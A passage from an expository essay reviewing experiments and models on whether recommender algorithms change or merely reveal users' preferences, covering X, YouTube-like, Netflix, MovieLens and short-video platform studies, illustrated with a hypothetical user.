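The algorithm can also change a user's chronological feed, because that feed consists of posts from followed accounts, and accounts followed while using the algorithmic feed stay followed until the user removes them. The researchers found that after people had spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, their chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. There was no such difference at the start.

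People who turned the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed. They kept the accounts they already followed, including any that the algorithm had led them to.

For Denise, the same process would work through subscriptions. Suppose the app recommends a boxing channel in March and she subscribes. If she turns off recommendations in September, she will still see the boxing videos, and they will now look like her own choice.

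Experiments in which people left Facebook altogether fit this explanation, because leaving also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which leaving reduced political polarization. In another, during the 2020 election, leaving reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

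The researchers randomized which feed people saw but not which accounts they followed, so they can't say how much of the change in opinion came from the newly followed accounts. People might have kept their new opinions even if they had unfollowed everyone. The study also never switched anyone from the chronological feed to the algorithm and back. We know that seven weeks of the algorithm would change what people see when they return to the chronological feed, but not how their opinions would then develop.

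### What a switch-off experiment measures

Let Y(A, C) be a person's average opinion, or her rating of something, when she has used the algorithmic feed in the past and then spends the experiment on the chronological one. The first letter stands for her past feed and the second for her feed during the experiment. The full effect of the algorithm is the difference between always having it and never having it, which splits into two parts:

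Y(A, A) − Y(C, C) = [Y(A, A) − Y(A, C)] + [Y(A, C) − Y(C, C)]

The first bracket is the effect that goes away when the platform switches the algorithm off, and the second is the effect that remains. A switch-off experiment like Meta's measures only the first, so the second could be any size even if the result is zero.

Denise rates boxing 9 in September, and without the app her rating would have reached 5. Suppose that seven weeks without recommendations would bring it down only to 8.5. Then

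9 − 5 = (9 − 8.5) + (8.5 − 5)

and the experiment detects a shift of 0.5 when the app has actually caused one of 4. An analyst who treated the 8.5 as her original taste would be wrong by 3.5 points. If exposure leaves a lasting trace, turning a recommender off does not recover the preferences that existed before it.

A switch-on experiment measures Y(C, A) − Y(C, C), which includes both temporary and lasting effects, but only those that appear during the experiment. It also requires people with little previous exposure to the ranked feed, who may be scarce on a platform where that feed is the default. A platform could solve this by randomly assigning new users to one feed or the other when they join. The result would still be an effect relative to a chronological feed, which is only one possible baseline.

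### Did different people react differently?

The asymmetry might instead reflect differences between the two groups, since people on X's chronological feed had chosen it over the default. On average, they were a little older than those on the default feed, more likely to have a college degree, and more likely to use X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. But they acknowledge that the groups may differ in ways they didn't observe, such as how much people want to control what they see.

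This undermines the comparison between the two experiments, though not either experiment on its own, because each compares people who started on the same feed. Perhaps most default users pay little attention to how X orders the posts they see, so neither feed would have changed their opinions, while people who choose a chronological feed react more strongly to what they read. In that case, switching the algorithm off would have no effect on default users' opinions because the algorithm hadn't changed them in the first place.

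The evidence on follows makes persistence more plausible but can't exclude this possibility, because the new follows also come only from people who had chosen the chronological feed. The university's summary goes too far in stating that continued following explains the asymmetry, since the paper states only that it helps explain it.

Selection could also have made the switch-on effect look too small. The algorithmic feed was the default, so many people on the chronological feed had probably used the algorithmic one before. People with no previous exposure might have changed more.

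A third phase would help settle the question. Researchers could move some chronological users to the algorithmic feed for seven weeks, return them to the chronological feed for another seven, and then compare their opinions with those of chronological users who never switched. Both groups would have started with the same preference for a chronological feed, so any remaining difference in opinion would be an effect of having used the algorithm.

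### Twenty-three minutes of slanted recommendations

Experiments that change only part of a feed give researchers more control over what people see. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025; not the team that ran the comics experiment) built a YouTube-like website and recruited 8,883 people for four experiments, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*.

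In the first three experiments, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose each next video from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. They watched for 23 minutes on average. Half-and-half recommendations included two videos that shared the political slant of the one just watched and two that opposed it, while slanted recommendations included three that shared it and one that opposed it. The recommendations came from YouTube's own network, which the researchers rearranged.

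The slanted recommendations changed what people chose. The share of liberal videos that conservatives picked was 12 percentage points lower with slanted recommendations than with balanced ones. In most comparisons, however, political attitudes did not detectably change. The exceptions came from one minimum-wage experiment, in which conservatives moved 0.03 to the right on an attitude scale from 0 to 1, and moderates whose first video was conservative moved 0.05. A move of 0.05 is equivalent to one person in five shifting one step on every five-point question.

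The fourth experiment tested whether increasingly extreme videos radicalize people. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme, and the increase in extremity had no detectable effect. Moderates did respond to whether the videos were liberal or conservative, so the survey could detect a change.

These results are evidence against the idea that a few slanted recommendations can radicalize most viewers. They don't conflict with the results from X, because the session ended after five videos, and anything participants saved for later couldn't fill a feed for the next seven weeks. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from months or years of exposure, or effects on a small, susceptible group.

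### Moving hostile posts up and down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed the position of hostile political posts in participants' feeds on X. Their browser extension sent each feed to a language model, which scored political posts on eight features, including hostility towards the other party and support for political violence. They counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features.

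The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. The extension left feeds unchanged for the first three days, then pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones for others. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed. Afterwards, participants rated how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party, from 0 to 100 degrees.

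| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small. A 23 percent increase in exposure also had about as large an effect as a 91 percent reduction, which is odd, although the intervals are too wide to tell whether the true effects were equal.

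Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarization on the same platform over a much longer period. This may be because replacing a whole feed changes many things at once, and some effects may cancel out. Meta's chronological feed, for instance, reduced uncivil posts on Facebook but increased political ones. By contrast, Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts they suspected of doing harm.

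Their result also suggests that some of a feed's influence is reversible. Most of their participants had presumably used X's algorithm for a long time, and they still became warmer towards the other party when the extension moved hostile posts down. This is compatible with a feed's influence persisting through the accounts people follow, because the extension demoted hostile posts even from those accounts. A chronological feed would not have demoted them.

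The researchers measured warmth only up to the day after the experiment, so the effect may have been brief. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but that difference was no longer significant in the final survey.

A longer experiment suggests that such effects do not keep building up. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months. One ranking promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and another added posts from credible news sources. Together, the five narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other party by about 1.5 degrees. If warmth kept growing by 2.11 degrees every week, it would rise by about 55 degrees in six months. The comparison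 is imperfect because the rankings were different and the extension worked only on desktop computers.

### Is a political opinion a preference?

Not every opinion in these surveys is a preference in the way that Denise's rating of a boxing video is.

Participants on X ranked policy areas such as immigration, inflation and crime by importance, which comes fairly close to measuring what they value. Opinions of the Ukrainian president mix values with beliefs about facts. A post that tells someone something new about him, true or false, can change their opinion of him without changing their values. Researchers could test for this by giving both groups the same accurate information at the end. Any difference between the groups' opinions should then shrink if it came from beliefs rather than values.

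Under the dynamic-reward model, a change in either beliefs or values counts as influence. The difference between the two matters more when we decide whose judgement to trust. Someone who changed her mind because of a false claim would probably want to change it back once she learned the truth, so we have a reason to discount her new opinion. We have no similar way to settle the conflict between Denise in January and Denise in September.

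The follows on X are closer to what a recommender is built to predict, because people follow accounts they want to see more of. But participants never rated the same posts before and after the experiment, so researchers can't tell whether their tastes changed or they discovered preferences they already had.

It also can't show that X gains anything by changing opinions. Engagement rose when the algorithm was turned on, but that could be because the posts were more appealing, even if the users hadn't changed. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), suggests that the shift may be a by-product of ranking for attention. To find out whether changed users are more profitable, as Bob was in the conspiracy example, researchers could show both groups the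 same feed after the experiment and compare how much each group engages with it.

### When the posts themselves change

All of these experiments randomize individuals, so both groups draw on the same supply of posts. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that this design misses a second effect of ranking. People who post learn which messages spread, then produce more of them, which gradually changes what is available to everyone, including people who never use the ranked feed.

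Suppose the woodworking channels Denise follows notice that near misses with table saws get far more views than careful joinery, so they start filming near misses. An experiment that moves her to a chronological feed would still show her near misses, because the channels now film them. Her feed and the ranked feed might look almost the same, and the researchers would find little or no effect, although the algorithm had changed both feeds.

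Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their design holds the supply of videos largely fixed. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarization more if a whole platform adopted them, partly because creators would have an incentive to make different posts. An experiment on scattered individuals can't test that prediction.

The mix of posts also varies over time, which could change the effect of switching feeds. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated switching users to a chronological feed and found that engagement increased in about a third of the months, whereas Gauthier and colleagues' experiment found the algorithmic feed more engaging. The simulation covers engagement and not opinions, but it suggests that the experiment's seven weeks in the summer of 2023 may not be typical.

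Researchers could capture changes in supply by assigning whole communities or countries to different algorithms, which would affect the people who post as well as the people who read. They can also study changes that a platform makes for everyone. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) examines three of these, from June 2016, January 2018 and January 2021, and measures how much political content reached people's feeds. But changing everyone's feed at once leaves no comparison group. The January 2021 change came in the same month as the attack on the US Capitol and a presidential inauguration, either of which could have changed what people posted and read about politics.

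## Field experiments and usage logs on tastes: created or discovered?

People who switched to X's algorithmic feed followed new accounts and kept following them. They may have come to like what those accounts posted, or they may always have been inclined to like it. The same doubt arises whenever a recommendation is followed by a lasting change in what someone watches. Denise's app may have created her taste for boxing, or it may have helped her discover one she already had.

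### A sleep reminder that kept people up

Luo and colleagues studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, the platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m. for eight days, it raised the ranking scores of these videos for a random 10 percent of users. The boost ended for each user once one reminder had appeared in her feed. The app serves an average user about 400 videos a day, so the campaign changed very little of what anyone saw.

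Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 from the control group. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75 percent higher in the boosted group and total use was 2.18 percent higher, although the platform had meant to reduce late-night viewing. The researchers then followed both groups for eight more weeks. Their weekly estimates, which they calculated slightly differently, show how long the effect lasted:

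| | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 4 weeks later | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | no clear effect |

Only 18 percent of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the control group, so the effect on people who received one must have been much larger than these averages. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93 percent among users who received a reminder because of the boost. However, that percentage is relative to average late-night use in the whole sample, including the users, about a third of the total, who never opened the app at night during the campaign. The increase would be smaller relative to the recipients' own usual late-night use, but it is still surprisingly large for one short video.

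### How one video could change a feed for weeks

Luo and colleagues think that the app had been showing some people too little celebrity content, and that their reactions to the reminders corrected this. In their formal model, θ is the share of a feed that a user would ideally like some category to take up, and λ is the share it does take up. The feed suits her to the degree

1 − (θ − λ)²

and the better it suits her, the more she watches. The platform doesn't know θ, so it sets λ equal to its current estimate, m₀. On average, new evidence moves the estimate to

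(1 − ω) · m₀ + ω · θ

where ω is between 0 and 1 and is higher when the evidence is more informative. Updating the feed is costly, so the platform does it only if the estimate has moved far enough.

Suppose Denise's ideal feed would be 60 percent boxing, but the platform estimates 20 percent. Her usual feed contains little boxing, so ω is 0.1 and the estimate rises to 24 percent. If the platform ignores changes of less than 10 percentage points, her feed doesn't change. A temporary promotion then puts more boxing in her feed and raises ω to 0.5. The estimate moves to 40 percent, the platform updates her feed, and the match improves from 0.84 to 0.96. She keeps watching more after the promotion ends because the feed now suits her better.

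The model assumes that people's tastes, θ, never change. It therefore shows how discovery could produce a lasting increase in viewing, but we can't use it to determine whether the campaign also changed people's tastes.

### Do the logs rule out a new taste?

To test their explanation, Luo and colleagues split the viewing of each category into two parts:

Videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that the user played

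The change in recommendations lasted after the campaign ended. Over the next eight weeks, the share of games videos in the boosted group's recommendations was 3.9 percent higher than in the control group's, while the share of videos about books was 2.4 percent lower. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign tended to gain the most. Luo and colleagues argue that if the reminders had merely persuaded people or offered novelty, the effect would have faded once the reminders stopped and would not have spread across so many categories.

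Users also played a slightly larger share of the videos the app recommended, in almost every category. Either the app had become better at choosing videos within each category, or users had become more willing to watch. Luo and colleagues favour the first explanation. They argue that if the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrity content, the increase would have been concentrated in related categories, and it wasn't. But they admit they can't fully rule out that the reminders made people more attached to the platform as a whole.

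As evidence against this possibility, they point out that the campaign had no detectable effect on live-stream viewing, which the short-video recommender does not control. This evidence is weak because their estimate for the campaign week is compatible with anything from a 2 percent fall in live-stream viewing to a 3 percent rise, a range that includes the 2.1 percent rise in total use.

Two other results give the discovery explanation only limited support. Luo and colleagues expected the algorithm to learn most about people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimated effects are largest for those people, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. Celebrity content gained 0.6 percent in the weeks after the campaign, much less than games did. The platform's ranking takes the time of day into account, so people who stayed up later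 may have seen more games for that reason alone.

Still, one short video about going to bed is unlikely to have given anyone a lasting taste for games, so the change more plausibly began with discovery. But people then spent eight weeks with a different feed, which could have changed their tastes as the drift models describe. Someone who discovered in May that she mildly liked gaming videos might have loved them by July because the app kept showing them to her. Luo and colleagues tested their explanation against persuasion, novelty, advertising and habit, but not against a taste that grows under the updated feed. The platform could have tested this by showing both groups the same videos in July and comparing how many they played.

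### What people expected of films they hadn't seen

If a recommendation teaches someone about an item, her expectations should change before she tries it. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, tested this on MovieLens, a noncommercial website that recommends films. Its users watch the films elsewhere and come back to rate them.

For each participant, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings. They sorted these into sets of three with similar predictions, then randomly assigned one film from each set to each of three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group and ask about them in surveys. It could only ask about films from the second group, and did neither with the third, the control group. The surveys asked participants what rating they would expect to give each film and how sure they were. The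 surveys showed only a title and a poster, so they could bring a film to mind without suggesting that it was a good match.

The experiment ran for six months in 2021, and the main analysis covers 1,006 people.

| Group of films | Share that participants watched |
|---|---|
| Control | 1.2% |
| Surveyed but never recommended | 1.4% |
| Recommended | 3.0% |

Bringing a film to mind therefore accounts for only 0.2 of the 1.8 percentage points that a recommendation added. Most of the rest seems to come from information. When participants had been unsure about a film, a recommendation made them surer and moved their expected rating towards the site's prediction. It also raised the chance that they opened the film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from a base of 1.2 percent. Participants were more likely to watch films they expected to like and felt sure about. *The Informational Role of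 Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, reports that beliefs mattered most for less experienced consumers.

Some of the difference may come from extra attention, because recommended films appeared on the home page, where people could click on them, and surveyed films did not. The site also displayed its predicted ratings, and experiments by Adomavicius and colleagues suggest that a displayed number can influence people even when it contains no information. But participants' expectations seem to have been reasonable, since on average they matched the ratings participants gave after watching.

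The experiment is good evidence that someone can watch more of what a site recommends without any change in her tastes. She may only have learned that she would probably enjoy it. People can also learn this about whole genres. Aridor and colleagues found evidence that watching a film made people surer how much they would like similar films, though a recommendation alone did not. Someone who enjoys her first Korean thriller may then watch ten more, and her viewing history will look as if her taste for them were growing.

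But like Luo and colleagues, they assume that how much a person will enjoy a film is fixed, and that she finds out by watching it. They tested how people learn what they will enjoy, not whether recommendations change how much they enjoy a film.

### Habits, and use that people would rather avoid

Use can also stay high because of habit formation, which economists define as current use increasing later demand. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) measured it in *Digital Addiction* by paying people to use social media less and then stopping the payments.

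They recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, a random group earned $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use. The table compares this group with the control group:

| Period | Difference in daily use |
|---|---|
| While the payments lasted | −56 minutes |
| 1 to 3 weeks afterwards | −19 minutes |
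| 4 to 6 weeks afterwards | −12 minutes |

If past use had no effect on later demand, the difference should have disappeared when the payments stopped. Participants accurately predicted how much they would use the apps after the payments, but they barely cut down in advance. Their reduction was only 12 percent of what Allcott and colleagues' model predicts for people who fully account for habit formation.

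The result still doesn't show that using the apps created a taste for them. *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, notes that habit formation could reflect learning or investment that benefits users. For example, someone who has worked out which accounts are worth following gets more out of each later visit. People who were paid to cut down may also have discovered that they preferred evenings without a phone.

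Allcott and colleagues also looked for self-control problems, meaning that people use the apps more than they would have chosen in advance. They gave a random group a tool for setting daily time limits that users usually couldn't override immediately. The tool reduced their app use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks, even though nobody paid them to use it. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

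From both parts of the experiment, the researchers estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes of use a day, or 31 percent. This is more than the 22 minutes the tool saved because, in their model, extra use today also increases use later. The estimate depends on assumptions about the shape of demand and how quickly habits fade. The participants were volunteers, and the experiment took place before much of the growth in short video. The experiment changed how long people used the apps, not what the apps recommended, so it doesn't measure how much recommenders contribute to the habit.

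These results matter for the sleep-reminder campaign because, in Luo and colleagues' model, more viewing indicates a better match. People might have ruled out some of the extra viewing at 3 a.m. if asked the previous afternoon. The algorithm may well have discovered what would keep them watching, but that is not always what they would choose.

### Measuring drift in usage logs

Most researchers can't run experiments on a large platform, so they look for changing tastes in records of what people watched or bought. *MEMOIR*, the work on Amazon reviews mentioned earlier, covers 99,355 people who reviewed electronics and clothing. Its measure of drift, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if someone's reviews have the same mix of categories in two successive months and 1 if the two months share no categories. The average is 0.795, which makes it look as if almost everyone's tastes are changing all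 the time.

But people whose tastes never change can get a similar score. Suppose Denise reviews one product a month, choosing its category at random from five she likes equally. Her reviews in two consecutive months will be in different categories four times out of five. The divergence is 1 when the categories differ and 0 otherwise, so her average is 0.8.

Real reviewers don't choose at random, but many probably write only one or two reviews in a typical month. The sample includes people with as few as five reviews, and the average person's reviews span 5.7 months.

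A researcher could estimate how much of the 0.795 is noise by randomly splitting each person's reviews in half and measuring the divergence between the halves. If each half contained about as many reviews as a typical month, only a higher divergence between real months than between the halves would be a sign of drift. One result in *MEMOIR* suggests that there may not be much drift. Removing the division into months reduced its recommender's accuracy by less than 2 percent.

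Even a real change in the mix of things people choose may not reflect a change in taste, because the recommender affects which options they see. Suppose Denise's app showed her 400 boxing videos in January and 1,600 in September, and she played 30 percent of them in both months. Her boxing views would have risen from 120 to 480, although she was no more willing to play a boxing video than before.

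We can't tell from the 30 percent whether her taste for boxing changed, either. Playing the same share of boxing videos in September might mean that she liked boxing more, if the app had shown her its best ones first and had only weaker ones left, or that she liked it less, if the app had become better at choosing them for her.

### What the Netflix estimates hold fixed

Netflix adds some randomness to its recommendations so that its algorithm can learn. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* uses it to separate the effect of a recommendation from what users would have chosen anyway. The data cover about two million American users and 7,000 titles over 35 days in early 2025. In simplified form, the value of title j to user i on day t is

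A_it · B_j + β_j · (1 if Netflix recommends the title, otherwise 0) + chance

Here B_j lists the title's characteristics, A_it lists how much the user currently cares about each one, and β_j is the boost from a recommendation. The researchers calculate A_it from everything the user has watched so far. Her tastes can therefore change from day to day, but the rule that turns a viewing history into tastes stays the same.

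They used the model to simulate replacing Netflix's recommender with simpler ones. The outcome is engagement, meaning the chance that a user watches anything on a given day.

| Replacement | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Matrix factorization, an older way of personalizing | −4% |

They also asked why someone who gets a Netflix recommendation for a title is more likely to watch it than an average user who doesn't. They attribute 51 percent of the difference to selection, because Netflix recommends titles to people who were already more likely to watch them. Another 7 percent comes from the boost any title would get from being recommended to an average user. The remaining 42 percent comes from targeting, because Netflix picks people on whom a recommendation has a larger effect.

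The researchers checked the model against a five-week experiment in which Netflix randomly made some kinds of titles more prominent. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the switching they observed. This is good evidence that the model captures how people respond over a few weeks when their recommendations change.

The 51 percent can include tastes that earlier recommendations created. If months of recommendations had given Denise a love of boxing documentaries, those documentaries would be in her viewing history, and the model would count them as her own taste. Netflix would then appear to have selected someone who already liked boxing.

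The simulated replacements have a similar limit. The researchers describe changing the recommended titles without working out what each person would previously have watched under a different recommender. The 12 percent is therefore the loss from giving today's users a list of popular titles, and it leaves out how their tastes might have developed if Netflix had always used such a list. The researchers say they are more interested in modelling how preferences change than in working out whether past choices cause later ones, and they decline to make precise claims about how much users benefit.

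### Designs that could separate creation from discovery

A better experiment would let everyone make the same discovery before randomizing the feed. Suppose researchers recruit people who have seen little boxing and ask them how much they expect to like it. Everyone then watches the same varied selection of good bouts and rates them. For three months, half of the participants get a feed with a lot of boxing and half get one with very little. Both groups then spend some time on identical feeds, known as a washout period, and finally rate a new set of comparable bouts with no predicted ratings on display. The average ratings might look like this (the numbers are invented):

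| | Little boxing | A lot of boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rating beforehand | 3 | 3 |
| Rating after the first selection | 5 | 5 |
| Rating after three months and the washout | 5.5 | 8 |

The rise from 3 to 5 would be discovery. The final difference of 2.5 would be much closer to a created taste, because it would be the effect of three more months of boxing on people who already had a fair idea of whether they liked it. Without the first selection of bouts, the experiment couldn't separate the two effects.

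The washout would have to be long. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, some of the effect remained six weeks after the payments ended, and in the sleep-reminder experiment, late-night use was still higher after eight weeks. The recommender in the sleep-reminder experiment had learned from the campaign, so the groups' feeds still differed during those eight weeks, which therefore did not count as a washout. Researchers would need to stop the recommender from using what it learned during the experiment and remove any subscriptions people had added, or the groups would go on seeing different videos.

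Measuring choices outside the platform would help rule out other explanations. At the end of the experiment, someone with no connection to the app could offer participants a ticket to a boxing match or a place in a woodworking class. If the group with more boxing in its feed chose the match more often, the app's layout and the habit of opening it could not easily explain the difference. MovieLens has a similar advantage because people watch the films elsewhere, although the researchers had to rely on participants' own reports of what they had watched.

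Even this design leaves some room for discovery, since three months of boxing could introduce people to styles that the first selection left out. Researchers could reduce this problem by also recruiting people who have followed boxing for years but never cared for it. They have little left to discover, so a lasting rise in their ratings would be stronger evidence of a new taste. That evidence might not convince economists who hold that tastes are stable and that people only get better at enjoying things.

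## Asking users what they want

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from people's choices, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. They have usually trusted choices more, because survey answers may not predict what people do. Recommenders also rely mainly on choices. But if a click can't show whether a user is glad they watched a video, the system could ask them and rank videos by their answers.

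### Tweets people engage with and tweets people want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of preference among 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, the researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown, and they also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

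The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations. All six differences are statistically significant.

| Outcome, as judged by the reader | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wants to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wants to see tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author (all tweets) | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author (political tweets) | +0.75 |
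| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Feelings about the reader's own political out-group afterwards | −0.17 |

Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed. But participants only slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, and they wanted its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen in an unranked feed.

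Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept each person's ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the ones Twitter's algorithm had picked. This was mostly because the new feed contained fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed.

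Breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility largely fixed this without filling the feed with tweets from the reader's own side. But that rule reflects both what users asked for and the researchers' own judgement about what is good for public debate. The simulation also chose from only twenty tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement, and nobody used the resulting feed.

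Some kinds of engagement are closer to stated preferences than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the personal values of 715 American X users, such as tradition and caring, with the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own. Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies hardly did, perhaps because people often reply to argue.

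In code the company published in 2023, a predicted reply could count 27 times as much as a predicted like. Someone who argues with posts she dislikes might therefore get more of them. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation experimentally, and their data on individual engagement come from only 149 people.

### Two selves, one click stream

When a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps, the host might conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, although she may be hoping someone will take it away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use this example to introduce a model in which each user has an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is in front of it, and a deliberate self, which thinks ahead. The platform wants to make users happy but observes only how long they stay.

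The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of a video to the deliberate self while it still wants to watch.
- W is the value of whatever else she could do in the time one video takes.
- q is the probability, after each video, that the deliberate self wants another.
- p is the probability that a video hooks the impulsive self, so that she goes straight on to the next one.

If she opens the app, the averages for one session are

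Value to the deliberate self = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

Number of videos = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

The first term of each formula covers the part of the session she wants. The second covers the videos she watches after she has had enough, each of which gives her nothing and subtracts W from the total value. If the total would be negative, the deliberate self doesn't open the app.

Suppose that for Denise v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, and that the app gradually switches to videos that are harder to stop watching but no better:

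| Probability that a video hooks her | Videos per session | Value to her deliberate self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 11 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 13 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 9/10 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

Engagement rises by half while the value of a session falls to zero, and then the user suddenly leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only p varies, the level of p that maximizes engagement always gives the user zero value.

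The app could also have reached 15 videos per session by finding videos that kept her deliberate self interested for longer. With p at 0 and q at about 0.93, a session would be worth 7.5 to her. The average session is 15 videos long in both cases, so the app can't tell from session length which change it has made.

Hooking the impulsive self isn't always bad, since compelling videos may also be better ones. If v rose by 0.04 for every 0.1 increase in p, the value of a session would climb from 5 to 6 as p went from 0 to 0.5, then fall to zero when p was about 0.9. An app that avoided compelling videos altogether would miss the initial gain.

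Neither self changes in this model. Denise's deliberate self wants the same things throughout, and unlike in habit formation, yesterday's viewing doesn't increase today's demand, so the gap formula works with the deliberate self's values as the fixed reward. A survey could help here by letting that self answer. But Kleinberg and colleagues assume that only the deliberate self's preferences count, and a person who enjoys an aimless hour of videos might disagree.

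### How far ahead a user must plan

Users can also try to correct a feed through their behaviour, as some listeners in the music-player experiment seem to have done. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out when this is worth the effort. In the model, users decide deliberately whether to start a video, but impulse determines how long they watch. The app maximizes engagement, so it recommends tempting videos unless a user's refusals show that she will keep turning them down.

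Suppose a woodworking video is worth 8 to Denise's deliberate self and a video of table-saw accidents is worth 7, but the accident video holds her attention for twice as long. Most other users like the accident videos, so the app recommends them by default. If Denise refuses one, she gets nothing from that recommendation but receives woodworking from then on. Let γ, a number below 1, be the weight she gives each recommendation relative to the one before. Then

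Value of refusing = 8γ / (1 − γ)

Value of giving in = 7 / (1 − γ)

Refusing is better only if γ is above 7/8. Shirali converts this into a planning horizon, 1 / (1 − γ), so Denise has to look more than eight recommendations ahead. In general, the horizon must exceed

(value of the better video) / (value of the better video − value of the tempting one)

If the accident video were worth 7.9, she would have to look 80 recommendations ahead to justify refusing it. Refusing a tempting video gets harder to justify as the video comes closer to satisfying her. A user who doesn't plan far enough ahead gives in and keeps getting the tempting videos.

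A "not interested" button makes this easier, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. Suppose each press takes 1 point from Denise. She can press the button and still watch the accident video half the time, which gives her 2.5 points on average, compared with nothing if she refuses the video outright. The horizon she needs falls from 8 recommendations to 5.5.

Shirali assumes that people's interests stay fixed during a session and that the app knows how each type of user behaves. If watching accident videos raised Denise's own rating of them from 7 to 8, she would no longer have a reason to refuse them.

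### When the answers move too

Surveys have the same problem. A survey can separate what Denise wants from what merely holds her attention, but it can't show whether the app changed what she wants.

Training a recommender on survey answers also doesn't remove the incentive to change people. In the conspiracy example, Bob's scores of −100 and 100 could be his honest answers to a survey after each step, and converting him would still be the best policy over three or more steps. A survey may even make such a change harder to notice, because the converted Bob would say he was happy with his feed.

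The Twitter experiment can't show whether this happens, because participants rated their tweets at a single point in time. Milli and colleagues note that the algorithm may also have shaped participants' chronological feeds by influencing which accounts they followed, as it did in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment.

Stated preferences can be hard to interpret. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports a 2026 poll in which 46 percent of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26 percent preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest social media users, 44 percent preferred algorithmic feeds and 38 percent chronological ones. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) suggests that the most frequent users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to like it.

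Heavy users may prefer algorithmic feeds because using them has changed their taste, but selection would produce the same pattern without changing anyone's preferences. Most large platforms use algorithmic feeds by default, so people who like such feeds have more reason to spend time there, and people who dislike them may use the apps less or leave. Age could also contribute, since Sky TG24 reports that it is strongly related to preferring chronological order, and heavy users may differ in age from everyone else. Heavy users also give the algorithm more data, so they may get better recommendations than light users do.

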